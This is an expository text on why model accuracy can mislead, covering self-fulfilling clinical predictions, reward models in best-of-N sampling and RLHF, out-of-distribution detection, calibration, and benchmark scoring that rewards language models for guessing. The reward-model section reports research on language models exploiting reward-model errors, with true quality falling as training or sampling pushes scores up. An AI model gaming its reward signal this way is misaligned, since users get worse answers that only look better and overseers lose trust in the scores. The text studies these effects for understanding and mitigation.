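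Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

- The loss is *$\gamma$-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Each dataset then has one clear best model.
- The loss is *$\beta$-jointly smooth*, which means that its slope changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data.
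- The data are *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* to the model. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by how far one would have to carry probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- The sensitivity is low enough that $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can continue forever without settling on a model. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. When the app puts the chance at 1, the road is clear, so the retrained app predicts 0. The road then jams, and the next version predicts 1 again. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are generally not convex in their parameters.

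Retraining may converge to a poor model. Stable models lie close to optimal ones when the loss is strongly convex and there is a limit on how fast it changes with the data, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

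### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients and survival for another 100. Until now, doctors have treated everyone. Of the 100 patients predicted to die, 40 would die if treated and 70 would die if untreated. The hospital decides that treating these patients is futile and stops treating them.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld from patients predicted to die |
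|---|---|---|
| Deaths among those predicted to die | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Deaths among those predicted to live | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Thirty more people die, and the model scores better on both measures. If the hospital then retrains it, the new model will correctly give the first group a 70% risk of death, and the doctors will have even more reason to withhold treatment. The retrained model is stable, and the extra deaths continue every year.

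Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when acting on an accurate model's predictions can harm patients and make those predictions come true. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped most. They die sooner, which widens the predicted gap in survival between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours.

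Their proof covers a simple case. One yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, it now treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment has changed, so the AUROC rises if that group's outcomes have moved away from the other's and falls if they have moved closer. Whether a rise is good news depends on the old practice and the new rule:

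| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Good prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Good prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High risk only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High risk only | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually large treatment effects. The table is meant for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, and it can mislead if other aspects of care changed at the same time.

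Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same setting, that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if the resulting changes in treatment did not affect anyone's risk. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not helped anyone through those changes.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate how such a mistake can become permanent. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the chance for such patients at 0%. If ECMO improves, the records won't show that it could now save patients like these, because none of them receive it.

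### Who will do badly and who will benefit

The hospitals in these examples used a prediction of who would do badly to judge who would benefit from treatment, which is a different question. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two decisions. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and they already know that it keeps them dry. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what will happen to the patient with the drug and without it.

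Write $Y(1)$ for whether a patient dies if treated and $Y(0)$ for whether they die if not. A hospital can treat patients with a high risk, or patients whose risk the treatment lowers the most:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] > t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X] > t$$

Suppose it can treat only 100 people, and has two groups of 100 to choose from:

| | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated | Deaths prevented |
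|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Group B | 40 | 15 | 25 |

A hospital that relied on a perfect predictor of death without treatment would choose group A, and 20 more people would die than if it had chosen group B.

The two rules can also differ in practice. American states have used models to find unemployed people likely to use up their benefits, and required those with high scores to attend job-search services and training. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Black and others that used a better prediction model than those of other states. In that study, predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped. A risk prediction may be enough when the help works for nearly everyone who needs it, as a large cash payment might for people about to become homeless. There can also be moral reasons to help those who are worst off, even if others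 would benefit more.

Estimating a treatment's benefit takes a different kind of evidence, because nobody can see the same patient both treated and untreated. In ordinary records, treated patients may do better even if the treatment does nothing, because doctors may have chosen the patients who seemed strongest. Adjusting for recorded features solves this only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if, among similar patients, some were treated and others weren't.

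A trial that assigns treatment at random meets both conditions by design. To learn whom the treatment helps, researchers compare its effect in different kinds of patients, which takes many more patients than measuring the average effect. A *quasi-experiment* uses a situation in which chance or an arbitrary rule largely determined who was treated. For example, if a hospital treats everyone with a score of 60 or more, patients just below and just above 60 should be nearly alike apart from the treatment. Comparing these two groups provides little information about the treatment's effect on patients with a score of 20 or 90.

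Using an accurate model may not improve outcomes, since staff may ignore it or respond in unexpected ways. To test whether it does, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. One such experiment gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme with the best estimated effects for each client, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, using data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Trials like these are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

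### When a model is trained to please another model

Language models provide a case in which the feedback is deliberate. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with people's judgements of which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. It gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

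$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. The reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates.

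Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its top score to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of what the language model writes. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 98%. But if the system shows the user the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, the user gets the bad kind whenever at least one of the $N$ is bad. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 15% for 16 answers and 63% for 100.

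Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a low average error can't rule out a large loss of this kind. They measure a reward model's error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on answers from the starting language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat{r}(x, y) - r^*(x, y))^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ is the true quality. The *regret* is how much worse the chosen answers are, in true quality, than those of some better language model $\pi^*$. It also depends on *coverage*, which measures how rarely the starting model gives the better model's answers:

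$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the better model always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 400 tries, $C$ is 400. A high $C$ means poor coverage. For every method of choosing answers, and every limit $C^*$ on $C$ from 16 up to the largest value possible, there is a case with this error in which

$$\text{regret} \geq \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^* \, \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$$

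With $C^* = 400$ and an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret can be at least 0.25. If the reward model is off by a full point on the one answer in 400 that matters, this adds only 1/400, or $0.05^2$, to its average squared error. More computing power doesn't help, because the method's only information about quality comes from the reward model. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't establish how often real reward models fail this badly.

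Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N sampling gets worse once $N$ is too large, and they saw this on school mathematics problems. As $N$ grew, the reward model's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

Reward models with higher test accuracy usually choose better answers in best-of-$N$ sampling with a moderate $N$. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a test that mostly asks them to pick the one good answer out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

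For RLHF, accuracy was a much weaker guide. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Low test scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because developers had built them from a different language model than the one being trained. The team concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

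A reward model's accuracy ignores how far apart its scores are. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly but provides little signal for training the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers the language model is likely to give. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold lower variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The variance also depends on the language model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

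Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together. It improved the language model more slowly than reward models that correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Across the reward models, improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues say that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

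Accuracy becomes more important as training goes on. In the same experiments, the less accurate reward models led to faster progress at first, but true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the language model exploited their mistakes. In best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the language model on the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

How well accuracy predicts the result also depends on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares two tests on 17 reward models used for RLHF. Accuracy on an older multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' quality, while accuracy on the paper's own test explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. Verdict accuracy predicted RLHF results poorly, but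 a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test predicts results better than earlier ones. Each paper favours the measure it introduces, so the evidence that ordinary accuracy can be a poor predictor is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

### Limiting the damage

Developers commonly add a penalty to RLHF that keeps the language model close to where it started, since the reward model's accuracy is best established there. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) justify such penalties in a way that also applies outside language models. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars tried to improve traffic. Average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drove normally, but when the cars learned to maximise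 it, the correlation broke down and commutes got longer. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty, a rise in the penalised proxy guarantees some improvement in the true goal. The penalty has to be larger when the original correlation is weaker.

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new human judgements, by giving more weight to old answers that the current language model is more likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chat. But reweighting can't supply judgements of answers unlike any in the old data, so developers still need people to compare some of the current model's answers.

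## Does an accurate model recognise inputs unlike its training data?

An accurate model does not necessarily recognise inputs unlike its training data. A classifier can be right about nearly every test image and still give a confident answer about a picture that belongs to none of its classes. The test set contains no such pictures, so test accuracy does not measure how the classifier handles them. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the training data contained few or no inputs of its kind. Monitoring a stream of inputs can show that the mix has changed, but someone acting on a single prediction needs to know whether that particular input is OOD.

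### Why a classifier always names a class

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a number $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1, with none assigned to "none of these". A classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane therefore has to divide 100% between cat and dog. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes both animals from aeroplanes. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier will be confident that it is one of them (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

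A model's *confidence* in its answer is the largest of these probabilities, and it can increase as inputs become less like the training data. The invented hospital's records contain only adults. Suppose its model gives a 60-year-old a 15% risk of return, and each year of age adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds. An 18-year-old then has a risk of 2% and a newborn 0.9%. The model's confidence that the newborn will not return is therefore 99.1%, which is higher than its confidence for any adult.

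In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, behave in the same way. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$.

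1. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
3. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ gains on all the others in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

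This works in almost every direction if no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the last region. With two classes, a logit difference of 1 gives 73% confidence, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because the brightness of a pixel has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on real images too. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They trained a second network with added noise images. Near each noise image, they searched for the variant that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained it to give all ten classes equal probability on that variant.

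| | Normal training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| Average confidence on CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Average confidence on house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Average confidence on 100 other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Average confidence on noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

On the familiar test set, the two networks have almost the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but their outputs on pictures of house numbers are very different. The extra training did not change the average confidence on pictures of other everyday objects, which look more like the training pictures than noise does.

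Changing the network's design can also limit its confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class outweighs the original ones far from the training data. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, such as a dog photo given to a classifier of cats and trucks.

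### Four ways to score how familiar an input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Most detectors work with an already trained classifier and need no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

**Softmax confidence.** The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*:

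$$s(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using a classifier's confidence as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so its probabilities were badly wrong. But its confidence was higher on a correctly classified digit than on a noise image 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is inaccurate as a probability.

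**Energy.** Softmax discards some information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 11 and 6 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of 7 and 2. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) propose a score that keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant, usually 1. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The energy is about −11 for the first pair of logits and −7 for the second. In one real case, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

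With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, softmax confidence accepted 51% of pictures from six unfamiliar datasets, and energy accepted 33%. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 with softmax confidence to 0.919 with energy, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. One weakness of the energy score, identified in *TriScore* (2026), is that it depends partly on which class a picture resembles, because some classes get larger logits than others regardless of the evidence. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

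**Distance.** Instead of the logits, a detector can use the *features*, here meaning the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features $e(x)$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

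The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together. A difference of 3 counts for less in a feature that normally varies by 10 than in one that normally varies by 1.

Another method compares an input with individual training examples. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used it on radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*.

1. Run a reference set of familiar images through the network and scale each image's features to length 1.
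2. Find the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the set.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of the reference images exceed.
4. Flag a new image if it is farther than that from every reference image.

The networks had been trained on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. In the four networks examined closely, the method flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise as unlike the training data. It also flagged 48–92% of the simulated images without added noise, although the networks classified these well. It flagged only 16–32% of real radar images, on which the networks were less accurate. An input can be unlike the training data without being hard for the model, so a flag doesn't mean that the answer is wrong.

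**Likelihood.** A *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it can be used to estimate an input's likelihood $p(x)$, but this estimate can be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test pictures took 3.46 bits per dimension, while pictures of house numbers, which the model had never seen, took 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number was more likely by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

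An input can have a high likelihood without being typical. If someone draws 3,072 numbers from a standard bell curve, the outcome with the highest density is all zeros, but in practice the squares of the numbers will add up to about 3,072. A blank, smooth picture can have a high likelihood for the same reason. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar pictures partly to their lower variance. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) mentions two rival explanations, that the models estimate the distribution badly and that likelihood depends mostly on low-level details that different datasets share. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several proposed corrections, including one for a picture's complexity.

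Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ would not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally likely among familiar inputs. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so a detector should flag the first and pass the second. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The numerator is then constant. Real unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers, are nothing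 like an even spread.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector passes 95% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones, and 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, or about 14%. With the catch rates from the energy experiment, that share would be 12% for energy and 9% for softmax confidence. For half the alarms to be correct while still catching those 80 unfamiliar inputs, the detector could flag only 80 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, about 0.8% instead of 5%.

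As with a test for a rare disease, the AUROC doesn't show this problem, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also report a measure based on the share of alarms that are correct. The detector could still justify 575 manual checks if a mistake is serious enough, because it lowers the share of unfamiliar inputs from 1% before screening to 0.2% among those that pass.

### Do more accurate classifiers make better detectors?

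For some years, the evidence suggested that accurate models do recognise inputs unlike their training data. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting new ones. This correlation was measured across datasets ranging from simple digits to 200 kinds of object, so it partly reflects that some datasets are easier for both tasks. But accuracy and detection also rose together among different classifiers trained on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

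Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier with lower test error is probably better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. The last step is weak, because calibration on familiar classes doesn't restrict what a classifier does with new ones.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the link on a larger scale in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They used 56 versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, which had the same design and were all trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. They combined each version with 21 detectors and tested it on eight unfamiliar datasets. The standard version is 76.19% accurate.

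| Versions | Rank correlation between accuracy and detection |
|---|---|
| Up to 76.19% accuracy | 0.38 |
| 76.19% accuracy and above | −0.082 |
| All | 0.04 |

The correlation of −0.082 means that, among good models of this design, accuracy is almost useless for predicting how well detection will work. It is too weak to suggest that developers should avoid accurate models. Many of the less accurate versions had gone through *adversarial training*, which protects a model against deliberately altered images but lowers its ordinary accuracy, so even the positive correlation may be partly due to that method.

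Krumpl and colleagues suggest why the link disappears. Modern training methods raise accuracy partly by blending pictures and discouraging extreme outputs. This makes the features of different pictures more alike and narrows the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. This most affects detectors that rely on unusually large values inside the network. The type of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of training method and detector accounted for 21%, much more than either did alone.

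Their results also show how higher accuracy can raise a detection score without making the model any better at recognising unfamiliar pictures. Softmax confidence separated correctly classified familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but misclassified familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.677. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by accuracy. If both stay the same while accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the overall AUROC rises from 0.838 to 0.861, because there are fewer misclassified pictures to confuse with unfamiliar ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.897 for both groups.

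The experiment uses one network design so that differences in design can't affect the results. A smaller check on another type, the vision transformer, agreed with the main findings. Developers have to test a detector on the model they will use, since neither the model's accuracy nor the detector's record on other models reliably predicts how well the detector will work on that model.

### Are detectors answering the right question?

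Li and colleagues argue that such tests will keep revealing failures because the usual detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax confidence and energy measure uncertainty in the model's choice among known classes, while distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Either kind of detector can therefore flag an input from the training distribution or miss one from a different distribution.

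A model can have low confidence on a familiar input because the input is ambiguous. Many ImageNet pictures, for example, show several objects, so more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on logits distinguished these pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar inputs that aren't ambiguous. They did about as well as guessing on close-up pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class.

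Distance measures fail to detect unfamiliar inputs when the network has not learned the features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it produced similar features for both, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

High accuracy didn't prevent such failures in language either. One model that judged whether one sentence followed from another was right about 96.3% of sentence pairs. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pairs, detectors based on its confidence also passed more than 95% of the pairs from one other dataset and more than 92% from another. A detector that flagged pairs at random would have passed 95%. (The first of these datasets poses the same kind of question, so the model may have answered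 many of its pairs correctly.)

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- *Larger models.* More varied training data gives a network more features with which to recognise new classes. To measure the best that any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. With the largest network they tried, its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult dataset.
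- *Training on outliers.* Developers can teach a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of the old ones.
- *An extra class for everything else.* A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice.
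- *Several models.* If models trained on the same data disagree about an input, it may be unfamiliar. But with more training data the models agree more, on unfamiliar inputs too, so this signal gets weaker.

The objection is a better argument against promising that a detector will work than against using one. On many datasets the two questions have mostly the same answers, so detectors do well there. A detector's value also depends on its purpose. A doctor who wants to avoid wrong diagnoses benefits from having an ambiguous X-ray flagged, whether or not it resembles the training data. For a noisy image or a scan from a new hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that gives the right answer to one that only flags the input as different.

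### When detection is possible at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what any detector could achieve. They call detection *learnable* for a set of situations if some method, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error in each situation as the data grow. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for all of them.

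Write $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ for the error of a classifier $h$ on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ for its error on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ for the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. A necessary condition for learnability is that for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha) \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

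The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that any available classifier can reach or approach. The condition therefore requires that classifiers can do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. This generally fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If the same X-ray could come from a patient with a known disease or a new one, flagging it is a mistake when the disease is known, and passing it is a mistake when the disease is new. The training data don't show how often the disease is new.

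Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose the hospital's records happen to contain nobody aged between 61 and 64. The hospital may treat such patients but not have seen one yet, or they may all go to another clinic, in which case they would count as unfamiliar. The records are the same in both cases. If the hospital does treat such patients, more records would narrow the gap, but smaller gaps would remain. Fang and colleagues prove that when the only restriction is that the two kinds of input don't overlap, detection is learnable with ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee may require more examples than anyone could collect.

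They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also prove that detection is learnable in some narrower sets of situations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend both kinds of result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that even if the amount of data needed may vary from one situation to another, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector passes an input if it is within $\tau$ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never passes an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training data cover more of the familiar inputs. In practice nobody knows $\tau$, and a new disease may look much like an old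 one. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data and popular tests are more favourable than the worst case.

### Calibration

Without a detector, someone might rely on the model's own stated confidence. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

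Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the right one. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

Calibration and accuracy can vary independently. A rule that gives every patient of the invented hospital a 15% risk of return is calibrated, since 15% return, but it can't identify which patients need help. Developers can change calibration without changing accuracy by dividing all the logits by a positive constant $T$, called the *temperature*. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers don't change. For example, if a model's two logits always differ by 2, its confidence is always 88%. If it is right 73% of the time, setting $T = 2$ lowers its confidence to 73%, which matches its accuracy.

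| Temperature | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |

Only the last version is calibrated. Choosing $T$ takes labelled examples, so the result is calibrated for the population those examples came from. Temperature scaling also doesn't remove the extreme confidence in Hein's theorem, because the difference between the logits grows without limit and eventually becomes large relative to any fixed temperature.

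Calibration can get much worse when the inputs change. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Hein's normally trained network was a little overconfident on CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of 94.9% and accuracy of 91.1%. On pictures of house numbers, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was zero, because none of its ten classes could be right. If one picture in ten were a house number, its accuracy would fall to 82% but its average confidence only to 93%, so the gap would grow from about 4 points to 11.

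Less drastic changes can also worsen calibration, as a new type of camera did for one of D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models. Bayes' rule can correct for a change in prevalence, but recalibration generally requires labelled examples from the new population.

### Language models that guess

A language model doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of answers and can write "I don't know". Whether it does depends on its training, and developers tend to train models to do well on the tests people use to compare them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know.

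They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and with a threshold of 90% it costs nine. The best strategy is to answer when the chance of being right is above the threshold and decline otherwise, so the score rewards a model for judging its own chances well.

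OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
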